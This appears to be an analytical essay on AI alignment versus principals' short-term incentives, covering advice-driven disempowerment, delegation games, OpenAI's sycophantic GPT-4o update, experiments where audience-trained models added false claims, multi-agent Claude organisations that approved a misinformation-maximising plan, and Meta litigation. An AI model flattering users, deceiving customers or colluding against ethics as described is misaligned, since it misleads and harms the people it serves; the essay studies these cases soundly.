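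Principals could also stop asking for advice because asking takes time. Another participant in the discussion argued that once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for its managers to reach an informed decision will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt replied that people could hand decisions over to AI systems and still ask now and then whether the arrangement was good for them, and that what mattered was who ultimately got to spend the profits.

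Even regular advice can leave people with less control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI system that can only talk. At each step, a person's behaviour is a mixture of what they would have done anyway and what the system's messages direct, and an "influence coefficient" gives the weight of the second part. Following advice raises the coefficient at the next step. Suppose it starts at 0.1 and each exchange closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. After ten exchanges, the advice would account for about 69 per cent of the person's behaviour. The person may still lack control over the relationship as a whole even though they are free to ignore any single message.

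There is some evidence that ordinary users defer to AI assistants in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found people who treated the assistant as an authority. Some appeared to follow its scripts word for word in personal decisions that depended on their own values. In data from user feedback, the potential for such disempowerment became more common over time, though the study could not establish why. These were private users, and a government with a staff of experts may behave differently. Still, the study suggests that when people trust an adviser enough to follow its advice, the adviser can end up making the decision. A well-aligned adviser might choose well, but its principal would gradually lose the ability to notice bad choices.

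Shulman worried about which adviser people would choose. He observed that hardly anyone would buy a service that promised to lie to them, and that even the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* was named after the Russian word for truth. But people prefer news that flatters their side, and they might ask an AI system to protect their faith or politics from awkward facts. A regime could train its systems to maximise citizens' loyalty and later find that its own leaders believed the propaganda. Shulman's best guess was still that AI would greatly improve people's grasp of the truth.

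Users also need some way to tell whose interests an AI adviser serves. Shulman said that if a politician asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends a rule that favours OpenAI, the politician has reason to doubt the advice. To reduce users' dependence on the developer, Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes that governments require AI developers to give third parties deep access to adapt their models, so that people could choose among competing providers of AI aligned with their own interests. Relying on AI advisers would then depend partly on regulation, even though the appeal of this approach was that aligned systems might make such measures less necessary.

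### How much a principal loses by holding back

The warnings are more likely to work if principals lose little by acting on them, and Christiano argued that they do lose little. Suppose that people on average save and reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one careful owner saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on things people value. He estimated that the owner's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

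The loss is smaller if growth is proportional to saving. The careful owner's wealth then grows at 95/99 of the average rate, so while the economy grows by a factor of 10,000, the owner's wealth grows by 10,000 raised to the power 95/99, or about 6,900. The owner loses 31 per cent of the original share. An owner who saved about 92 per cent of their income would lose half. The corrected figure strengthens Christiano's point, since the careful owner spends five times the average proportion of their income and still ends up thousands of times richer. He added that taxes, and the seizure of property in war, redistribute wealth much faster than differences in saving do.

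But the result depends heavily on the size of the handicap. An owner whose wealth grew 20 per cent more slowly than average would keep only 16 per cent of their original share, and one whose wealth grew at half the average rate would keep 1 per cent.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a very small disadvantage in the long run but expected a larger one early in a race. Critch described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group emerges within A that cares more about efficient business, in a way too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. The group makes A more productive, so B feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. The two groups gradually take over their cultures.

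Christiano asked why the efficient group would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest in future influence. Critch answered that their easiest way to do so would often be to invest in the efficient group or copy it. Christiano accepted that the group would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but still saw no reason for its initial lead. Critch also expected efficiency-minded groups in rival countries to cooperate with each other. Christiano objected that an American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them. They did not settle the disagreement, and Critch's story still doesn't explain the group's initial lead.

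Solving alignment could help careful AI companies win races against less careful ones. Greenblatt considered two companies that start level, where chance puts the more careful one anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, all equally likely. If alignment is solved, the careful company hardly needs to slow down and wins almost half the time. If it isn't, the company might stop for a month to work on it. It then finishes first only if chance has put it more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, the company's overall chance of a good result is one in six.

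Greenblatt saw this month as a one-time delay for the company, and took the example to show that unsolved alignment was the real problem. The other participant expected the delays to continue, because a company also needs evidence that its system is aligned. Gathering good evidence would still take a lot of time even if the system were perfectly aligned, and a rival willing to skip the tests would keep gaining time.

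The cost also depends on what the principal wants to preserve. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone takes only about 1 per cent of world GDP, and that this share would fall as AI made the world richer. Another commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers with the rest, while its rival employs ten AI workers. The commenter argued that investors will prefer the rival. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive, with some of them in control, does not require anyone to keep employing them. Christiano's careful saver is therefore a good model for an owner who spends some profits on human welfare, but a poor one for a board that insists on reviewing every decision, because the delay could reduce the company's growth by far more than 4 per cent.

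### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models part of this dispute mathematically. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then interact. The game has separate payoffs for what the agents want and what the principals want. The principals' loss is the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the average payoff they actually get.

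In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront, but if both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. If the passengers' preferences match those of the cars, alignment is perfect, but the passengers still get an average of 1 less than if the cars had split up.

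Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, separate the possible causes of a loss.

| Measure | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | An agent has the same preferences as its principal |
| **Individual capability** | An agent responds as well as possible to what the others do |
| **Collective alignment** | All the agents have the same preferences as each other |
| **Collective capability** | The agents recover everything that self-interested play would have cost them |

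Multiplying all of someone's payoffs by ten doesn't change what that person would choose, so Sourbut and colleagues put payoffs on a common scale before they measure alignment. They then prove that perfect individual alignment and capability can coexist with an almost total loss. For example, suppose that in the two firms' race each firm gets 100 if both hold back and 1 if both rush, while a firm that rushes alone gets 101 and leaves its rival with 0. With perfectly aligned and capable advisers, both firms rush. Each loses 99, which is 98 per cent of the range between the best and worst payoffs. With the original payoffs of 6, 3, 10 and 1, the loss is 33 per cent.

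The main theorem sets an upper limit on the principals' loss. In simplified form, with all payoffs on the principals' scale, it is:

loss ≤ misalignment + mistakes + (1 − *c*) × *g* + imbalance

The first term shrinks as each agent's preferences approach those of its principal. The second covers the agents' individual errors. In the third, *c* is collective capability and *g* is the gap between the best average result and the worst one that competent but self-interested agents could settle into. The last term covers agents that cooperate well but give some principals' interests too much weight. They may reach a result that can't be improved for one principal without hurting another, but that still falls short of the best average.

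For the original race, *g* is 6 − 3 = 3. If the firms' advisers are perfectly aligned and competent, the other terms are zero and the loss is at most 3 × (1 − *c*). Better alignment cannot reduce this bound further, but advisers that recover half of the possible gain from cooperation would cut it to 1.5. The terms are added, not multiplied, so perfect alignment removes only its own term, much as in the case where either failure is enough for a catastrophe.

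Sourbut and colleagues prove that any combination of the four scores is possible in some game. This doesn't refute Shulman's claim that capable and honest AI advisers would in practice also raise *c*.

Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten possible outcomes each, varied one measure and held the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they thought was because coordination is easy in such small games. The theoretical limits became less precise in larger games. They also found alignment much easier to estimate from limited data than capability. To measure how well agents cooperate, a researcher has to see them act both alone and together, and to know what better results they missed.

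The model leaves out most of what the argument about advisers concerns. Principals take no actions after delegating, so they cannot hear a warning, ignore it or replace the agent. Each has exactly one agent, and people outside the game don't count. The principals' preferences are fixed, and the loss is measured against those preferences, however short-sighted. If the manager with the one-year bonus is the only principal, an AI agent that carries out Plan S has perfect individual alignment, and the manager's loss is zero.

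## What happened when AI products were tuned to short-term measures

Real principals often want several things at once, though the delegation model takes their preferences as fixed and known. A product can give them one of these things at the expense of another. Four cases show this happening after people tuned AI systems to measures such as approval, sales, profit or time spent: a chatbot update, two experiments, and a group of lawsuits and laws over products that hold people's attention. For each case, it is useful to ask what the principal wanted, whether the model delivered it, who noticed the harm and who repaired it.

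### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained the cause in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of ChatGPT's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward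 signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

To see how this can happen, suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user feedback carries a fifth of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it carries two-fifths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each shift a fifth of the weight to user feedback would therefore pass if tested separately, but combining them would make the model start to flatter people.

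OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage flattery. But the company also wanted people to like ChatGPT, and a thumbs-up is a quick way to measure that. Users who gave one presumably wanted that answer at that moment. So the model won users' immediate approval while breaking the company's rules.

Before the launch, automated tests gave good results, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. However, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery as such. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI launched the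 model on the basis of the good results despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI monitored the release for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day and required no intervention by a court or regulator.

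OpenAI then promised to test for flattery before each launch and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to stop a launch. It also said it would block launches based on testers' judgements, even when A/B tests look good. That promise concerns how managers use evidence, so the repair went beyond the model's training.

OpenAI resembles the Mark in Korinek and Balwit's social network example who is dismayed by what his system has done, which would make this a failure of direct alignment. This reading relies on OpenAI's own account, in which the company treats the launch as a mistake in measuring and weighing evidence and does not discuss commercial pressure. The quick withdrawal is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, but the flattery was strong enough to show up within two days. Milder flattery might have raised approval without drawing complaints, which would have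 given the company less reason to look for it.

### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a model directly on an audience's choices. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

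The audience was 20 simulated people with different personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini. For each item, they commented on two messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of them preferred. In a variant called *text feedback*, the researchers also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou were standing in for a company or campaign that wants to beat its rivals, although they also told the models to stay truthful.

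Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The results for text feedback are below. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| **Sales** | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
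| **Elections** | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| **Elections** | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| **Social media** | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| **Social media** | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The models improved on the measures they were trained for, though Qwen barely improved at sales. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product listing never mentioned the material, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of "at least 78". Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements, rising from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama.

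The evidence is uneven. In their abstract, El and Zou report a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. This is Llama's increase from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, or about three more pitches in every thousand. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales reported alongside it came from the other training method. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those runs it flagged the same share before and after training. Qwen's social media result is much stronger, because false claims nearly tripled and all three runs agreed closely. But Llama's posts became more popular while their false claims fell by 29 per cent, so a model can sometimes gain popularity without making more false claims.

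The simulated audience is another weakness. Its members judged each message once and could not buy the watch case, find that it wasn't silicone and send it back. El and Zou note that real people may know enough to punish a fabrication, which could reduce the problem. They also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18 per cent, and populism in campaigns by 19 per cent. False claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which had risen with the original audience, fell slightly.

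The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. Participants compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, almost the same rate as in the simulation. The test measured which description people said would make them more likely to buy, not whether they would have been satisfied afterwards.

El and Zou noticed the false claims because they checked for them. A company that tracked only sales would have seen a successful product. El and Zou suggest running similar checks during training, but they did not test whether this would remove the falsehoods while keeping the extra sales.

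When the researchers tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job because of its election content. A developer can therefore refuse to let customers train its models for certain measures. The researchers found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Consultancies and software teams made of AI agents

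*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one model working alone with several copies of the same model working as an organisation. Großmann cites this experiment as evidence that alignment does not compose. Five of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

In ten of the twelve tasks, the AI systems acted as consultants to a client who had asked for help with a goal such as higher profit or lower costs. Each task was based on a case in which a US federal agency had accused a company of breaking the law. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed each other.

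In the other two tasks, the systems wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the researchers made misinformation attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In both tasks, a team could do better on the business measure by accepting more harm.

These systems had two principals. The client wanted a business result, while Anthropic had trained the models to follow its constitution for Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations gave the client more of what it had asked for than single agents did, but followed the constitution less closely. People rated 74 of the consultants' proposals for ethics without being told which kind of system had written them. The organisations averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. An automated grader gave them 0.42 and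 0.85. Single agents refused more requests, and refusals scored high on ethics, but excluding refusals narrowed the gap by only about 22 per cent.

Transcripts suggest why the organisations did worse. Managers divided the work, and an agent that had to produce only a financial projection tended to think about nothing else. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Simply adding a review step did not close the gap. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system itself, but approved the plan without pointing out the conflict.

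The researchers then repeated the experiment with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. The figures below are the differences between an organisation and a single agent, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
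| **News recommendation** | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap almost disappeared. Anthropic had specifically evaluated Opus 4.5 for safety when it acts as an agent. Better alignment work may therefore be the reason, but comparing two models is not enough to establish that. In the news task, single agents and organisations both improved by about 0.21, so the gap between them did not change.

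Where the ethics gap closed, the organisations' business advantage also disappeared. A client who cared only about the business score would therefore have less reason to pay for an organisation of Opus 4.5 agents, and might prefer to keep using Opus 4.1. The client's incentive was unchanged even though the developer had largely fixed its systems' behaviour.

Shen and colleagues deliberately claim only that such gaps exist in some realistic settings. They chose tasks to bring out the conflict, and their human raters were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics. Claude Sonnet 4 had similarly large gaps, but the researchers found no general gap in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics in both arrangements. The single agents' average of 0.72 also supports the caveat in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the individual agents may not have been fully aligned.

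### What courts and legislatures changed

The longest record of AI tuned for engagement comes from social media, where recommendation algorithms choose what each person sees. New Mexico sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023. The state alleged that Meta had described its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its employees, and that features built to maximise engagement foreseeably harmed children's mental health. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. The penalty was $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 for each violation, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

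Education Week (2026) reports that the jury also found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. If that is right, Meta resembles the Mark who learns what his system is doing and changes nothing, and it would have learned nothing new from better tests. Meta disputes the finding and has said it will appeal.

In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution, the standard example of an externality. His order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and requires Meta to hide like counts on their posts by default. It also restricts AI chatbots, requires warnings, and bans overnight notifications to minors. Meta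 must report to the court twice a year for five years.

The judge did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations. He reasoned that other platforms use them too, so restricting only Meta would harm it while its competitors kept using them. The same problem arises in the race between two firms, where reforming one of them does not help. A court hearing a case against one company is badly placed to solve it, and the state's justice department has asked legislators to pass a social media safety law.

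The order had little immediate effect on the product. It covers only children in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline for introducing the changes. The financial pressure was also modest. The two sums add up to $942 million, while Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The total is less than six days' profit, and the share price fell by under half a per cent after the ruling. But New Mexico has only about 2 million of the country's 340 million people. Orders of the same size per resident in every state would cost Meta more than two years' profit.

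Private lawsuits have added to the pressure. One day after New Mexico's jury verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. One juror said the jury wanted the companies "to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The sum is tiny for companies this large, but the verdict could influence thousands of similar cases. Meta has appealed, and YouTube said it would appeal too.

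TikTok and Snap settled the Los Angeles case before the trial began. In May, Meta and other social media companies settled with a Kentucky school district whose lawsuit was a test case for about 1,200 others, according to Fortune (2026).

The largest sum came from a federal case in California, in which Tech Policy Press counted 29 states with claims against Meta. Four of them went to trial first, in August. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that Meta agreed later that month to pay $17 billion, subject to the judge's approval. That is more than three months of Meta's 2025 profit, so it is a far stronger incentive than the New Mexico order. Tennessee, which was in the middle of its own trial against Meta, will receive more than $750 million, according to The Daily Memphian's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

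The states had also accused the head of Instagram of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that reminds children to close the app, when very few teenagers used it. California's law on companion chatbots relies partly on similar reminders.

There is even less evidence about the laws on companion chatbots, because neither New York's ban nor California's annual reporting requirement for companies has taken effect yet. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry can uncover evidence, but it does not require a company to change its product unless an order or settlement follows.

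Legal action was slow. New Mexico won its order 32 months after filing its lawsuit, whereas OpenAI withdrew its update within days. It is also uncertain whether courts have chosen the right remedies. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features do the most harm. She expects the evidence against any one feature to be weaker than the evidence against all of them together. If she is right, a court that restricts only some features may achieve less than it hopes, and researchers will have to measure the result.

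### Which failures needed outside force

Technical work could have detected and repaired the GPT-4o failure, because OpenAI was willing to act once it recognised the problem. A test for flattery would probably have given the testers' doubts more weight. Developers also seem able to repair much of the gap that Shen and colleagues found, since a newer model nearly closed it in two of three settings. They still need a better method for the news task.

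The jury found that Meta knew about the harm and kept the features, so the company needed outside pressure to give it a reason to change them. Technical researchers can help later by testing whether time limits and hidden likes improve children's lives.

Dealing with the failure in the sales experiment would take both alignment research and governance. A developer can check every pitch for false claims, but a company that sells more because of those claims has little reason to run the check. US law already bans deceptive selling. An automated checker would help a regulator apply that law to thousands of pitches, but someone would have to verify its results, which varied a lot between runs.

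These four cases show that both kinds of failure occur, but not how common each is. The sample is also unrepresentative because of how the cases came to light. OpenAI published an account of its mistake, states and families sued Meta, and researchers designed the two experiments to look for conflicts. A chatbot that flatters people slightly, keeps them subscribed and never provokes a complaint would not appear in such a sample.

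Meta's recommendation algorithms are the closest of the four to a system that faithfully serves a principal with bad incentives. An appeal could still overturn the findings against the company, and it is unclear whether Meta acted against its own long-term interest. If engagement features earned more than the penalties cost, the decision was short-sighted only with respect to the children, and a far-sighted adviser who cared only about Meta's profits might have recommended it.

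## Where one more researcher adds most

Misaligned AI systems and short-sighted principals both cause harm, so both problems deserve work. Someone choosing a job needs to compare how much their own work would add to each, which depends on their skills and on how many people already work on it.

### Why the economist should do the governance

Suppose an alignment researcher can produce either 10 units of alignment work in a year or 4 units of governance work, such as designing bonus contracts and liability rules. An economist can produce either 1 unit of alignment work or 3 of governance. The researcher can produce more of either, which economists call an *absolute advantage*.

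However, the researcher gives up 2.5 units of alignment work for each unit of governance work, while the economist gives up only a third of a unit. The economist therefore has the *comparative advantage* in governance.

| Who does what | Alignment | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher does alignment, economist does governance** | 10 | 3 |
| **They swap** | 1 | 4 |
| **Economist does governance, researcher helps for a quarter of the year** | 7.5 | 4 |

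The last arrangement produces as much governance as the swap and 6.5 more units of alignment. So even people who want more governance than the economist can supply should assign the economist's whole year to governance before assigning any of the researcher's time to it.

The researcher should move to governance full time only if a unit of governance work is worth more than 2.5 units of alignment work. The economist should switch to alignment only if a unit of governance work is worth less than a third of a unit of alignment work. Between those limits, people can disagree a good deal about which problem matters more and still agree about who should work on each.

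Governance work includes many different tasks, but the example treats it as one. An economist can redesign a manager's bonus, but probably can't tell from training records whether a company rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking. Much of technical AI governance is machine learning work of this kind, in which the alignment researcher may well have the comparative advantage. The figures also describe people who have already specialized, whereas a student who could still enter either field has no alignment expertise to give up.

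### How a newcomer's value falls as a field grows

Comparative advantage helps match people to tasks, but it doesn't show how much another unit of either kind of work is worth. A common estimate assumes that people take the easiest useful projects first, so each newcomer is left with harder ones and adds less. In the usual version, total progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people, *N*, so one more person adds an amount proportional to 1/*N*.

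Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 50 on principals' incentives. If the two problems are equally important and hard, a newcomer adds 20 times as much (1,000/50) by working on incentives. A newcomer who would be only 40 per cent as productive there still adds 8 times as much.

If 2,000 economists and lawyers who study executive pay, consumer protection and competition also count as working on principals' incentives, the field has 2,050 people instead of 50, and the less productive newcomer adds a fifth as much there as in alignment. The break-even point is 400 people. Whether the newcomer should join therefore depends on who is counted, even though the newcomer and the problem are the same.

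Most of those economists and lawyers have probably never studied an AI company, so counting each as a full member of the field overstates its size. Ignoring them is also a mistake, because a good paper on bonuses at banks may apply directly to bonuses at AI companies. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had the same problem with pandemics. A note in its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts annual spending on disease outbreaks at about $130 billion, but cites an estimate that only $1 billion to $10 billion of relevant spending goes towards the worst possible pandemics. The upper figure is about 8 per cent of the total. If 8 per cent of the 2,000 economists' and lawyers' work is relevant, they count as 160 people, and the newcomer adds about 1.9 times as much by joining them as by joining alignment.

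### Who is working on what

80,000 Hours roughly estimates that about 1,000 people research alignment and control, and puts the number working on many other AI risks in the tens. (Control researchers look for safeguards that would prevent disaster even if a system were misaligned.) One of the smaller fields concerns the use of AI to concentrate power. It overlaps with the study of principals' incentives, although someone who wants to seize power may be very patient.

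The figure of 1,000 for alignment is based on a broader count of people working on AI safety. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, which includes governance. Nearly half of the people counted may therefore not work on alignment, and some may already work on rules for companies.

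The results below use the 600 technical staff as the number for alignment. The first row uses 30 people as an assumed figure for "tens."

| Who counts as working on principals' incentives | People | Newcomer's value relative to alignment | The same at 40 per cent productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only specialists in a closely related AI risk** | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| **All non-technical AI safety staff** | 500 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
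| **Those staff and 2,000 economists and lawyers** | 2,500 | 0.24 | 0.1 |

The first row happens to match the invented example, because both numbers are 40 per cent smaller. The middle row probably understates the need for newcomers, since many of the 500 work on dangers from very powerful AI and do little work on quarterly profit or addictive chatbots.

Governance has also become less neglected. McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff for 2022, which would have given non-technical work a 3 to 1 advantage in the model. By 2025 the technical group had doubled and the non-technical group had grown fivefold, which cut the advantage to 1.2 to 1. If both kept growing at the same rates for another year, there would now be about 760 technical and 850 non-technical staff, and a shortage of people would no longer be a reason to choose governance over technical work.

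These counts start from lists of known organisations and miss some. When a reader named several missing organisations, McAleese replied that they had not come up in the search and promised to add them. Omissions affect the comparison only if one side has more of them. The counts probably make governance look more neglected than it is, because they could easily miss a university economist or a consumer protection official, who may never use the words "AI safety".

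Alignment and control receive less money than the publicity around AI suggests. 80,000 Hours gives about $1 billion a year as an upper estimate of their funding. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on making AI more powerful.

Work on gradual disempowerment is closer to the subject of principals' incentives, and very few people do it. 80,000 Hours also published a profile of this problem, which Kulveit and colleagues described, and it lists only four organisations where people might research it. According to the profile, the work needs people with backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science, as well as machine learning, and good solutions may not exist. A problem that few people work on is a good choice only if those people can make progress. If principals' incentives were 20 times harder to improve than alignment, the 20-fold advantage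 in the first row would disappear.

### Doubts about the model

80,000 Hours compares problems by multiplying their scale, solvability and neglectedness. *Scale* is the good done by solving a given share of the problem, *solvability* is the share solved by a given percentage increase in resources, and *neglectedness* is the percentage increase that one more person or dollar represents. *Against neglectedness* points out that the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done by one more person or dollar, which is the quantity the comparison is meant to estimate. The three factors can help people organise their estimates, but they don't provide evidence about how fast returns diminish.

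The essay treats that as an empirical question whose answer varies by problem. It argues that returns should fall more slowly in larger problems because they contain more tasks at every level of difficulty. For example, building a robust system of global governance would take far more work than eliminating one parasitic disease, so it would take longer to run out of good projects. Changing what companies and governments want also looks like a very large problem.

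Suppose a newcomer's value falls with the square root of the number of people instead of the number itself. In the original example, the less productive newcomer adds 1.8 times as much by joining the 50 people, down from 8. If the economists and lawyers count too, the newcomer adds 0.28 times as much, up from 0.2. The choice still depends on who is counted, but the two results now differ by a factor of about 6 instead of 40.

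Some problems may not have diminishing returns. *Against neglectedness* describes problems that yield almost no benefit until the last piece is in place, such as developing a vaccine, and suggests that making advanced AI safe could be one of them. If a solution to alignment needs a fixed amount of work, the thousandth researcher contributes as much as the tenth. 80,000 Hours instead thinks that many small improvements in alignment together reduce the risk a lot, a view that fits diminishing returns better.

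Funding also complicates the comparison. In a reply to the essay, someone at 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources by multiplying its money by its number of people and taking the square root. Alignment has roughly $1 million a year for each of its 1,000 people. If the 50 people working on principals' incentives have $100,000 each, one more person adds about three times as much to effective resources in alignment, where there is more money for computers and assistants. But if progress grows with the logarithm of effective resources, funding no longer affects the comparison, and the newcomer again adds 20 times as much by joining the smaller field. So comparing the fields requires knowing how progress grows with effective resources, even if the funding estimates are correct.

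Finally, the essay argues that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, and that someone may be far better suited to one cause than another. 80,000 Hours answered that its framework already allows personal fit to change the result by a factor of up to 100. It now advises that a great economist should look for ways to apply economics to the problems they think matter most, rather than drop everything to become a biologist. For someone who already knows how to design a bonus contract, this advice agrees with the simple example of comparative advantage.

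### Critch's forecasts for 2030

A career lasts decades, so a field's future size matters as well as its current size. In November 2020, Critch scored ten areas of AI research on how much they could help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. Four of the ten areas are most relevant to the choice between alignment and principals' incentives.

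| Research area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference learning** | Work out what people want, in a form an AI system can use | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| **Interpretability** | Make the reasoning of AI systems understandable | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| **Computational social choice** | Combine many people's preferences into one decision | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
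| **Accountability** | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a crude ranking, which Critch did not calculate himself. For 2020, accountability comes first with 56 out of 100, followed by interpretability with 48 and computational social choice with 35, while preference learning gets 1. Using the forecasts for 2030, accountability still leads with 40, but interpretability falls to 16, behind computational social choice with 28.

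"Neglect" in these scores can mean that a field is small in absolute terms or small relative to its task. Critch gave human–robot interaction a 4 for 2020 because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it, though he would have given it a 3 for its absolute size. The same distinction applies to principals' incentives. Absolute size matters to a newcomer hoping to shape a young field, while someone asking where society needs more people needs to compare the field's size with the task.

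Critch expected companies to pay for research on preference learning, since it helps them build products people want and advertisements they click on. His forecast has nearly come true, as companies now routinely train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. But some tasks in a crowded area can still be neglected, such as testing for flattery, which was missing from OpenAI's launch process.

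Interpretability is also developing as Critch predicted. He thought companies would invest in it because developers work faster when they understand their own systems. Google DeepMind has an interpretability team led by Neel Nanda, and an 80,000 Hours guide credits him with helping to build a thriving field by mentoring less experienced people. But the guide also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Critch warned that he might become less enthusiastic about interpretability if it served mostly commercial or military aims.

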